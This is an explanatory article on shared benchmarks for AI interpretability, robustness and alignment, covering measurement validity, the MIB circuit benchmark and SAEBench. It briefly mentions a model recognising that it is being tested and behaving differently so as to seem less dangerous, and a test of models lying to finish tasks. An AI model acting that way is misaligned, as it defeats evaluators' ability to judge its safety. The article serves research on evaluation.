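# Shared benchmarks and standards for AI interpretability, robustness and alignment

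## What a shared benchmark has to get right

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models or methods. The modern practice dates from the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which was a main funder of ambitious AI projects but had no good way to tell whether any of them had made progress. DARPA moved the field to narrow, concrete problems with public data, and results counted only on further data that the builders had not seen. Much of machine learning still works this way.

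Three areas of AI safety research would like tests of this sort that rival companies and independent groups all accept.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network when it produces an output. Many researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they believe carries out a given task, such as adding two numbers. Tests are meant to measure whether a method has found the right components, for instance by disabling everything else and checking whether the network can still add. Other researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the first network's internal activations as a sum of a few directions, hoping that each direction matches a concept.

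Robustness is how well a model performs when someone is trying to make it fail. For an image classifier, a test might measure the share of pictures it labels correctly after an attacker has slightly altered the pixels. For a chatbot, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge (a person or another model) counts as producing the forbidden result.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes alignment as whether a system follows human intentions and values. A test could, for example, measure how often a model lies to its user when the lie would help it finish a task.

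### Benchmarks, protocols and standards

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. The metric is the rule that turns raw results into a score. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric gives credit for each answer that exactly matches the correct one.

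A protocol is the full written procedure for running a test, from the model version and settings to scoring and reporting. The GSM8K paper gave its own model a calculator because arithmetic slips could distort a test of reasoning. A laboratory that runs the same questions without a calculator is using the same benchmark under a different protocol, so the difference in scores can't safely be attributed to the models. Many such choices are built into the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and memory, and collects its answers.

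A de facto standard is a test that most of a field uses although no official body has adopted it. The ImageNet Challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand classes, was the de facto standard in computer vision for years. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of technical terms, defines a formal standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". In AI, the term must also cover requirements that a regulator or an industry authority adopts, with or without consensus.

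Popularity and official approval are both poor evidence that a test works, and reviewers of published benchmarks have often found better evidence missing. Official guidance is also new. NIST, the American standards agency, released draft guidance on benchmark testing in January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

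### A ruler for self-esteem

*Reliability and Validity of Measurement*, a section of a psychology textbook, gives the example of someone who believes that a long index finger goes with high self-esteem, and so measures people's self-esteem by holding a ruler against their fingers. The readings would at least have excellent reliability, which is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing give the same score. The same finger would give the same number next week, and a colleague using the ruler would get that number too.

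Reproducibility is also easy to achieve. It means that another group can obtain the same result from the published protocol, and a group on another continent could follow the protocol "from the lowest crease to the tip, in millimetres".

The number still has nothing to do with self-esteem. The ruler lacks construct validity, which is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is named after, and repeating the measurement would never expose the fault.

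AI tests often give inconsistent results. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that a language model's answers can vary between runs even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness. One cause is how a provider batches requests. Judges add further variation. More trials and better record-keeping can reduce these problems, but it is harder to ensure validity, which means that a test measures what people say it measures. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, give the standard example, in which people claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark has measured its accuracy at answering maths problems. A model that had memorised the answers would score well without showing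 any ability to reason.

The analogy also makes benchmarks look better than they are. A ruler measures length, and everyone agrees on what length is. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts this with AI benchmarks, which it describes as indirect measures of abstract constructs that have no definite metric.

Psychologists have long faced this problem, and they collect several kinds of evidence that a test is valid. They check whether its items cover the whole property (content validity) and whether its scores predict later behaviour (predictive validity). They also check that scores correlate with other measures of the same property (convergent validity) but not strongly with measures of different properties (discriminant validity). The last check also applies to AI. If models' scores on an honesty test rise and fall with their scores on a general knowledge quiz, the honesty test may be measuring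 knowledge. According to the textbook, psychologists stop using a measure if they cannot show that it works.

### What a common test is for

People want to use a common test to compare methods, to check what a developer says about its model, and to set a threshold for a decision. Each use needs more evidence than the one before. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M(F) of a set of models F, together with extra assumptions A, imply a conclusion I. Somebody has to defend those assumptions, and a stronger conclusion requires more of them.

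Comparing methods is the least demanding use of a benchmark. They argue that three conditions are enough to conclude that method X will beat method Y on further problems of the same kind: the test items are independent of both methods (nobody trained on them, for example), the items are drawn independently from one population, and there are enough of them to keep the effect of chance small. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough, they note. A constant error doesn't affect the comparison, just as a ruler missing its first centimetre makes every finger measure a centimetre too long but still puts the fingers in the right order.

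If model X scores higher than model Y on a set of prompts, we can conclude that X is safer only if the scores are a valid measure of safety for both models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on tests in which people attack AI models, argues that applying the same procedure to both models is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. A prompt that suits one model can work badly on another, so giving both the same prompt can make the comparison unfair.

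Checking a developer's claim requires more of a benchmark. The claim is usually about a level, such as a model refusing nearly all dangerous requests, and a benchmark with a systematic error gets every level wrong. An outside group has to be able to reproduce the figure, and the figure has to hold up on other reasonable tests of the same thing and under the conditions in which customers use the model. The test also has to measure what the claim describes. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) criticizes grand claims about general reasoning that rest on narrow benchmarks such as graduate-level exam questions. The exam scores can be accurate and still not support such claims.

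Using a benchmark score as a threshold requires further justification. If a company will release a model only when its attack success rate is below 5 per cent, somebody has to show that the harm to expect below that line is acceptable. No benchmark score contains that information, even if the measured rate is accurate and valid. Freiesleben and Zezulka require a decision rule to reflect utility (what the outcomes are worth), be fair across subgroups, and have no negative systemic effects. The last condition looks the hardest to meet in AI safety, since a threshold gives every developer a reason to train towards the test. The average may also be the wrong statistic, because an attacker who can try a thousand times needs only one attempt to work.

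NPR reported in September 2026 that developers may restrict a model or postpone its release after a bad evaluation. In the same article, researchers said that evaluations often cannot predict how a system will behave in the real world.

A crude test is sometimes good enough for a threshold if the threshold is set cautiously. For example, a model that fails easy hacking exercises, even with every help the testers can give it, probably cannot do the hard ones. But relying on such a test requires evidence that it errs only on the safe side. A model that recognises it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) may change how it behaves, which can make it seem less dangerous than it is.

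### Why the three fields start from different places

Image robustness has the best starting point because researchers can define its target mathematically. A classifier f is robust at an image x with correct label y if f(x + δ) = y for every change δ that alters no pixel by more than a small amount ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this holds.

Measuring this robustness is still hard. Nobody can try every permitted δ, and an exact proof is infeasible for most large networks, so testers run attacks that search for a δ that changes the label. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The accuracy that survives a set of attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true figure (sampling error aside). When two groups disagree about a defence, one of them can settle the matter by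 finding a stronger attack. But the definition covers only small pixel changes and leaves out fog, odd camera angles and stickers on road signs.

Benchmarks for language models lack most of this advantage, because there is no agreed ε for sentences and a judge has to decide whether a reply is harmful.

Interpretability researchers can often ask a clear question, such as which components of a network produce a behaviour, but they lack ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the method being tested. A person can say whether a photograph shows a dog, but nobody wrote down the mechanism of a network that learned to add from examples, and researchers trying to discover it would be using the very methods that need testing. They can instead build small networks with a mechanism they already know, though real networks may work differently. Or they can score a method on some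 indirect sign of success, which again raises the question of what the score measures.

Bean and colleagues observe that alignment benchmarks often target phenomena with contested definitions, such as "harmlessness." Members of MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that builds benchmarks, made a similar point in IEEE Spectrum in April 2024, when they set out to test AI safety. They wrote that hardware speed can be measured objectively, whereas safety is "subjective, contextual, and contested." For example, an adult who wants financial advice and a child who wants help with a story face different risks.

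*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework from the social sciences that at least shows where such a disagreement lies. It has four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by "harmless". The systematised concept is one explicit definition, such as "gives no practical help with violent crime to an adult writing in English". The instrument is the prompts, the judge and the metric, and the measurements are what the instrument produces. Two laboratories that disagree about the instrument can run more experiments, but if they disagree about the definition, more data will not help, and they have to negotiate or publish separate scores under separate names.

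### The parts a standard has to fix

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that authors state the intended interpretation, population, protocol and decision use before treating a difference in scores as a difference in ability. A test shared by many groups has to specify more than these four things.

- The property, in a definition precise enough that two readers would include and exclude the same cases, together with the use the score is meant to support.
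- The items and their ground truth, or an honest statement of what stands in for ground truth. Some items should form a held-out test set, which the organisers keep private so that nobody can train or tune on it.
- For robustness, a threat model and an attack set. The threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and is able to do. A person typing into a chat window and a person with a copy of the model's weights are different attackers, and a defence can stop one and not the other.
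- The metric, including how it combines repeated attempts. Counting an item as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds gives a different quantity from the average over the ten.
- The judge. If it is a model, the standard has to name the version and the instructions it receives, and somebody has to compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample.
- The protocol and harness: model version, provider, prompts, settings, tools, number of trials, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. The International Network separates two matters here. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do, provided that the testers record what they changed and tune on separate items from the ones they report. The Network's guide leaves attacks on safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, outside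 its scope, so it does not settle these choices for much of robustness and alignment.
- The body that adopts the test, with the authority to correct faulty items, replace leaked ones, number the versions and withdraw the test once the best models all score near the top.

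## Interpretability: comparing methods that locate mechanisms

People who invent a method for finding circuits usually choose the task, network and metric for testing it themselves, which makes it hard to tell whether a new method improves on an old one. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common test. The team came from eleven universities and research institutes, and their affiliations include none of the companies behind the leading chatbots.

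MIB has two tracks. In circuit localization, researchers look for the components and connections that perform a task. In causal variable localization, they look for where a network stores a particular quantity, such as the 1 carried when adding 17 and 25.

### What MIB holds fixed

Both tracks use the same four tasks.

- Indirect object identification (IOI): the network completes a sentence such as "Nick and John were at the car dealership, and Nick offered a nail to". The right answer is John.
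- Arithmetic: the network adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple choice: the network picks the colour of an object from four options, after the question has stated the colour.
- ARC: the network answers school science questions, also with four options.

Researchers had already studied the first two tasks heavily. The team chose the other two because few people had studied them, to check whether earlier progress was real or came from tuning on familiar examples. The second track also includes RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities.

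Four of the five models are ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion), all far smaller than the models companies now sell. The fifth is a tiny network that the team trained to contain a known circuit.

Every prompt comes with a fixed set of altered versions, called counterfactual prompts. In one, Bob, rather than Nick, offers the nail, so the sentence no longer has a right answer. Everyone has to use the same pairs because the counterfactual partly determines the task. For example, if it replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, which is easier than working out who should receive the nail.

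Anyone can download the training, validation and public test prompts, but a second test set is held out. For IOI, the held-out set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public test prompts. Researchers upload their circuits or features to be scored on it, and the results go on two public leaderboards.

### Scoring a circuit

Language models of this kind are transformers. They consist of attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks called MLPs, which process the information at each word. MIB treats these components as connected points in a graph, and a circuit is a subset of that graph.

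To test a circuit, the harness runs the network on the original prompt but replaces the value of every component outside the circuit with its value on the counterfactual prompt. This replacement is a form of ablation. If the circuit produces the behavior, the network should still answer "John". Testers could instead set the other components to zero, but that might put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use.

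The harness then measures how strongly the network still prefers the right answer. A network gives every possible next word a raw score, known as a logit, and m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that the counterfactual favours. Faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where C is the circuit, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A circuit with f = 0 recovers none of the preference, and one with f = 1 recovers exactly as much as the whole network has.

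Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because networks contain components that make the right answer less likely. A circuit that leaves them out gives "John" a larger advantage than the whole network does. Some researchers want this because they are looking for the components that help, while others want to explain everything the network does, including the components that hurt. Mueller and colleagues found that people had used "faithfulness" for both aims, so they split it into two metrics.

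Both metrics cover circuits ranging from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best.

In an invented example with only four sizes, m is 5 for the whole network and −3 with everything replaced, so the denominator is 8.

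| Connections kept | Method A: m | Method A: f | Method B: m | Method B: f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 7 | 1.25 | 5 | 1 |
| 100% | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

To get the area, we multiply the width of each interval by the average of f at its two ends. Method A has a CPR of 0.1 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.125 = 1.00, and method B has 0.95. For CMD we do the same with the distance of f from 1, which gives 0.225 for A and 0.05 for B. So A has the higher CPR, although B's circuit matches the network with a tenth of its connections.

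Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, criticise both metrics for weighting all circuit sizes equally. Performance at 1 to 2 per cent of the network counts as much as performance at 50 to 51 per cent, where nearly any method has recovered the behaviour. Circuits with more than a fifth of the connections make up four-fifths of the range of sizes, but researchers are usually looking for small circuits. Their alternative gives small circuits more weight.

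### Which circuit methods won

The most direct way to find a circuit is to replace one connection at a time and see how much m changes. This takes a separate run for every connection, so it is too slow for large networks. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how quickly m changes as each internal value changes. EAP-IG-inputs refines this by averaging the gradients at several points between the counterfactual input and the real one.

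Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both metrics. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22 across eleven combinations of model and task, while randomly chosen circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. Its average CMD of about 0.07 was only slightly better than plain EAP's average of about 0.08, but its lead on CPR was larger. On IOI with Gemma 2, EAP-IG-inputs scored 3.70 and plain EAP 1.28, so both methods found circuits whose outputs favored the right answer more strongly than the whole network's did.

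Testing each connection directly gives exact effects, but it did not always get the best score. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 with GPT-2 and 0.49 with Qwen 2.5. The team ran it on fewer examples because it was so slow, which may partly explain the result. It also tests connections one at a time, and the effect of removing two together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Methods that select neurons (single dimensions of the network's internal state) generally scored much worse on CMD than those that select connections. Mueller and colleagues think a likely reason is how MIB measures circuit size. A neuron counts as a small fraction of every connection that leaves its component, including connections that don't matter for the task, so a circuit made of neurons can't be as sparse as one made of individually chosen connections.

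### Scoring a concept inside the network

We can't tell how a network works just from its answers. In a write-up on the forum LessWrong, Evan and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a network that adds three numbers. It might add the first two and then the third, or add all three in one step, and its answers would be the same either way.

An interchange intervention can help distinguish such possibilities. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs and copies part of its internal state from one run into the other. In MIB's example, the inputs are 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, and the hypothesis is that the network has a variable for the carried 1.

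1. Write down a simple model of addition with that variable. For 17 + 25 it is 1, because 7 + 5 is more than 9. For 30 + 47 it is 0.
2. In the simple model, work out 17 + 25 with the variable forced to 0. The answer is 32 instead of 42.
3. Run the network on 17 + 25, but overwrite the features that supposedly hold the carried 1 with their values from 30 + 47.
4. See whether the network also answers 32.

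An answer of 42 would suggest that the features don't matter here, and 77 would suggest that they hold much more than the carried 1. A method's score is the percentage of pairs on which the network and the simple model agree after the swap.

The methods define features differently. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is supervised and uses the simple model's answers to learn new directions in the network's internal state. Other methods start from features defined without reference to the task and learn which of them to swap. These features can be neurons, principal components (the directions in which the state varies most) or SAE features. The crudest method swaps the whole state.

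Some of MIB's results are below, as percentages averaged over the network's layers.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, ARC (Easy), Llama 3.1 | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the answer, multiple choice, Gemma 2 | 79 | 56 | 55 | 48 | 43 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 | 75 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
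| Carried 1, Llama 3.1 | 52 | 52 | 47 | 41 | 35 |
| Carried 1, Gemma 2 | 31 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

DAS usually won, which did not surprise Mueller and colleagues because it builds its features for the variable being tested. The comparison between SAE features and plain neurons is more informative because both get the same help in choosing features. Of 16 such comparisons, SAE features won one by a single point, tied one, and lost the other 14 by up to 14 points.

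This is strong evidence against using these SAEs to find a variable that the researcher can already name. It is weaker evidence against SAEs in general, because the team used two public collections of them, and people also use SAEs to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for. The averages hide some variation too. In the best layer for a city's continent, SAE features scored 70 on Gemma 2 and neurons 65. Mueller and colleagues describe the SAE results as high-variance, sometimes close to the best method and sometimes close to the worst. (SAEBench, an older benchmark, compares SAEs only with one another.)

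Scores for the carried 1 are at chance for Gemma 2 and only slightly better for Llama 3.1. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or the models may not have one, since a network can add numbers without carrying the way children learn to. Without ground truth, the scores can't show which explanation is correct.

### When other teams used it

In 2025 BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, invited teams to compete on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two methods in the other track. One of the circuit teams included four of MIB's authors, two of whom also helped write the findings paper.

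The best CPR scores came from an ensemble that averages the importance scores of four circuit-finding methods. It scored 2.43 on IOI with GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs and 2.30 for the best earlier method. But the ensemble was entered for only three of the eleven combinations of model and task.

The team that included MIB authors resampled the training data and dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample to the next. This method's CMD was between 0.01 and 0.08 on eight of the nine combinations of task and model the team entered. On the ninth, multiple choice with Llama 3.1, its CMD was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 of plain EAP.

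Many of the improvements in CMD are too small to trust. On multiple choice with Qwen 2.5, the ensemble lowered the best earlier score from 0.05 to 0.04, on a test of only 50 questions. When Mueller and colleagues scored EAP-IG-inputs on the same task, they got 0.08 in their main results and 0.13 on the private set. That difference of 0.05 between question sets is larger than the 0.01 difference between methods. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner and that the best method seemed to depend on the metric.

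In the other track, the only team added non-linear functions to DAS. On Llama 3.1, the simpler of its two methods raised the score from 75 to 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. It didn't help with the carried 1, where it scored 53 and ordinary DAS scored 54. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can find almost any feature, including ones that the network doesn't have. In that case the method itself has learned the variable, and a high score is weak evidence about the network. The simpler method did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but Arad and colleagues still want further checks.

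Researchers kept using MIB in 2026, but often only parts of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a new attribution method on MIB's Llama tasks and copies the scores of older methods from the original MIB paper. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses both of MIB's metrics, takes MIB's prompts for two tasks and makes its own for another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report scores on the public test prompts. This reuse is spreading MIB's definitions, which is how a de facto standard begins, but the private set protects only scores computed on it, not those computed on public prompts.

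### Networks with a known mechanism

Another way to get ground truth is to choose the mechanism first and then build a network that implements it. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known from the program.

The objection to these networks is that they were not trained. Evan and Garriga-Alonso explain that Tracr's weights are distributed very differently from trained weights, so a method could work on a Tracr network and fail on a trained one.

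*InterpBench* (2024) answers part of this objection by training networks to follow a circuit chosen in advance. It contains 85 small transformers based on Tracr programs, and one based on a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found for IOI. The training penalises three kinds of failure:

- The network gives a wrong answer on an ordinary input.
- After an interchange intervention on a component inside the chosen circuit, the network's answer differs from the one that the intended mechanism would give.
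- An intervention on a component outside the circuit changes the answer.

According to Evan and Garriga-Alonso, these networks have weights much more like those of ordinary models. They also suspected that the third penalty had a loophole because the training intervened on only one outside component at a time. Two such components might learn the same function and compensate for each other. Each would then appear to have no effect when tested alone, and the known circuit would be incomplete. In their own training, they intervened on a random selection of about half the outside components at once.

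Even without the loophole, similar weights don't guarantee similar mechanisms. InterpBench's tasks are also simple, people designed the circuits, and the training discourages the duplication and untidiness that ordinary networks may have. This makes it an easy test, better at exposing clear problems with a method than at showing that the method works on ordinary networks.

MIB's fifth model is a network of this kind, with six layers of four attention heads each. Because the right connections are known, Mueller and colleagues could check directly whether each method ranked them above the wrong ones. Here they measured the chance that a randomly chosen right connection scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give about 0.5.

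The results differ from the faithfulness rankings. EAP-IG-inputs, the overall winner, scored 0.71, behind five other methods. One of those, a version of EAP, scored 0.78 here but had a poor CMD of 0.29 on IOI with GPT-2, where EAP-IG-inputs had 0.03. Testing each connection directly scored only 0.28, worse than guessing. Results from a single tiny network can't show that faithfulness picks the wrong circuits in large ones, but this is the only test in MIB with a known answer, and no team in the shared task has a score on it.

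Finding the right components doesn't explain what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that MIB and similar benchmarks test only where a circuit is. It uses InterpBench to build a new test of explanations of how a circuit works.

### What replaces the missing parts

A faithfulness score depends on what replaces the removed components. MIB uses values from the counterfactual prompt, while other researchers use zeros or a component's average value over many prompts. In MIB, methods that found circuits using counterfactual values beat versions that used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the scoring also used counterfactual values, so part of the advantage may come from matching the scoring rule.

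The choice of ablation can greatly affect the results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with ones from other inputs gave completely conflicting results about the same neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work on IOI in which each combination of replacement method and metric found a different part of the published circuit, and none found all of it. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), changing the ablation can even reverse the ranking of methods, so this software toolkit evaluates circuits in six ways.

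MIB fixes the ablation, which makes results comparable but doesn't show that they would hold under another reasonable ablation. A benchmark could report scores under two or three kinds of ablation and count one method as better than another only if it scores higher under all of them.

Even with a fixed ablation, faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) runs each discovery method with 30 random seeds per task and compares circuits of the same size from the same method. In one setting, which used zero ablation, choosing the more faithful circuit from a misranked pair lowered performance on new prompts by an average of 11.75 percentage points. This average covers only misranked pairs, so the typical loss from relying on faithfulness is smaller.

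Averaging the ratios from individual prompts can also mislead. In another invented example, the whole network prefers the right answer by only 0.1 on one prompt and the circuit prefers it by 0.3. The ratio is 3, which looks like a serious mismatch although both preferences are tiny. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats such cases as artefacts of the metric and recommends adding up the preferences over all prompts before dividing.

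An overall score can hide failures on particular prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) divides MIB's questions into those a model answers correctly and those it gets wrong, and examines whether circuits explain the errors. Llama 3.1 gets 122 of 586 harder ARC questions wrong. For safety work, the errors may matter more than the correct answers, because researchers often want to know why a model did something it shouldn't have.

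MIB is also limited by its small set of tasks. It has four, more than the one or two in most earlier papers, but all of them have short answers that a program can check. Good results on these tasks don't show that a method would find the mechanism behind a long plan or a lie told over several turns of conversation.

### Whether a faithful circuit is the true one

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows by example that faithfulness (how well a circuit reproduces a network's output) can't identify the true circuit. In the example, a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1, so the output always equals the input. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B, although the network uses both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because these two circuits are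 equally small.

Intervening on single components can rule out incomplete circuits. If we force B to 1 when X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but a circuit that leaves out B predicts 0. After enough such tests, only the circuit with both components fits.

Something similar happens in trained networks. In small networks that compute a simple logical function, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds many circuits that work perfectly and several valid interpretations of each. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that the same is true of language models. It proves that, under certain assumptions, several circuits with little overlap are faithful to the same task. The proof doesn't establish how often researchers will find such circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* offers some evidence from three families of language models, where alternative groups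 of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), different defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable in function. The paper also mentions earlier work in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation. Circuits like those might be different descriptions of the same mechanism, in which case it would matter less which one a method found. Disagreement over circuits matters most when someone wants to rely on one as evidence that a model is safe, and it has led to calls for auditing standards.

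A stricter benchmark could require several kinds of evidence. *MechRL* (2026) checks whether a circuit contains the components people had already identified, whether the behaviour collapses when the circuit is removed, and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse. The first check is useful only where a trustworthy earlier analysis exists, but researchers can run the other two on any network whose internals they can access.

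Removing a circuit can understate its importance, because networks sometimes have backups. In GPT-2, certain attention heads are responsible for much of the model's performance on IOI, and others take over if those are disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that when they disabled each group separately, the backups appeared more important, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14 for the main heads. When they also held other components at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the main heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 against 0.60 for the backups.

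They propose two extra metrics. One measures how much of a model's performance on the task disappears when the circuit is disabled. The other subtracts the average damage to other tasks, so that a method gets little credit for finding components that the network needs for everything. On MIB's public test prompts, a single run of their method beat the published circuits of a rival method, MAttr, on both metrics and on CMD. However, they designed the metrics alongside their method, so it would be more convincing if another group used the same metrics to compare methods it had not invented.

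## Interpretability: the common tests for sparse autoencoders

MIB tests SAEs on variables that researchers can already name, but when people use SAEs to discover new concepts, they have no list of right answers to check against.

### How an SAE works

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors, and can represent more concepts than the vector has entries because the directions overlap slightly.

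An SAE tries to recover those directions. In its basic form it computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder (W_enc and b_enc) turns the activation vector x into a much longer list z, and the function σ sets nearly all the entries of z, called latents, to zero. The decoder (W_dec and b_dec) stores one direction for each latent and adds up the directions of the active latents to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training brings x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few latents active. The average number of active latents, known as L0, is usually between 20 and 200, out of tens of thousands.

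Since nobody knows which concepts the model uses, researchers have mostly judged SAEs by reconstruction, meaning how close x̂ comes to x at a given L0. Reconstruction is an imperfect proxy because an SAE with unlimited latents could keep a separate one for every possible input and reconstruct each input perfectly with one active latent, without explaining anything.

Rewarding sparsity can also distort the latents. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "pig" and one for "mammal". Both should be active on the word "pig", but training can turn "mammal" into "mammal except pig" so that only one is active. Researchers call this feature absorption. The label "mammal" would then be wrong in cases that are hard to predict.

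Many SAE designs try to do better. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct x from its first few latents alone and from progressively larger groups, which pushes general concepts into the first latents.

### What SAEBench measures

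*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight metrics in one package so that people can compare these designs on more than reconstruction. The team also released more than 200 SAEs covering seven designs. Most of the fifteen authors were independent or worked at small research organisations, and one was at Anthropic. They did the work in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, with a grant from Open Philanthropy.

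- Loss recovered: the harness replaces x with x̂ inside the model and measures how much of the model's ability to predict the next word survives.
- Automated interpretability (autointerp): a language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict which of fourteen other passages activate the latent.
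- Sparse probing: the harness picks the k latents that best distinguish, for example, French text from other text, and trains a simple classifier (a probe) on them. The score is the probe's accuracy.
- RAVEL: the harness edits latents to make the model believe, say, that Paris is in Japan. The score averages how often the edit works and how often other facts survive, such as that Parisians speak French.
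- Feature absorption: the metric checks how often a latent for words starting with S, for example, misses such words because other latents have taken them over.
- Unlearning: the harness suppresses latents linked to dangerous biology and checks whether the model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which need a little more explanation.

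For SCR, the harness trains a probe to recognise a profession from biographies in which profession and gender always go together, so the probe may rely on gender. It then sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the probe on balanced biographies. The score is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the biased probe and a probe trained on balanced data that this closes. For example, if the biased probe is right 60 per cent of the time, the probe trained on balanced data is right 90 per cent of the time, and removing the latents raises the biased probe to 70 per cent, the score is 0.33.

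TPP uses one probe for each of several professions. For example, the harness removes the N latents that matter most to the nurse probe. If that probe loses 25 points of accuracy and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.20. A high score suggests that the SAE represents the professions in separate latents.

Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual values of L0. Reconstruction alone would rank them below those designs, so the choice between them depends on whether the other metrics deserve more trust. Karvonen and colleagues cautioned that sparse probing barely distinguished the designs, that some metrics were noisy, and that any single overall score would need arbitrary weights.

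They also required every metric to be deterministic, so that anyone who repeats the test gets the same score. But fixing the random choices in a test hides how much the score would have changed with different ones.

### Five scores for one SAE

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard and audits six of its evaluations. One of the six, sae-probes, was added after SAEBench was published. It is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and trains the probes more carefully. The audit leaves out the absorption test because that test diagnoses one particular fault, and the unlearning test because it needs chat models.

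Chanin began by running each evaluation five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The SAE never changed, so any difference between the five scores was noise. From their standard deviation s, he worked out how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each can tell them apart with 95 per cent confidence:

minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. If we knew the noise exactly, the first number would be 1.96, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it, which raises the number to 2.78.

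| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
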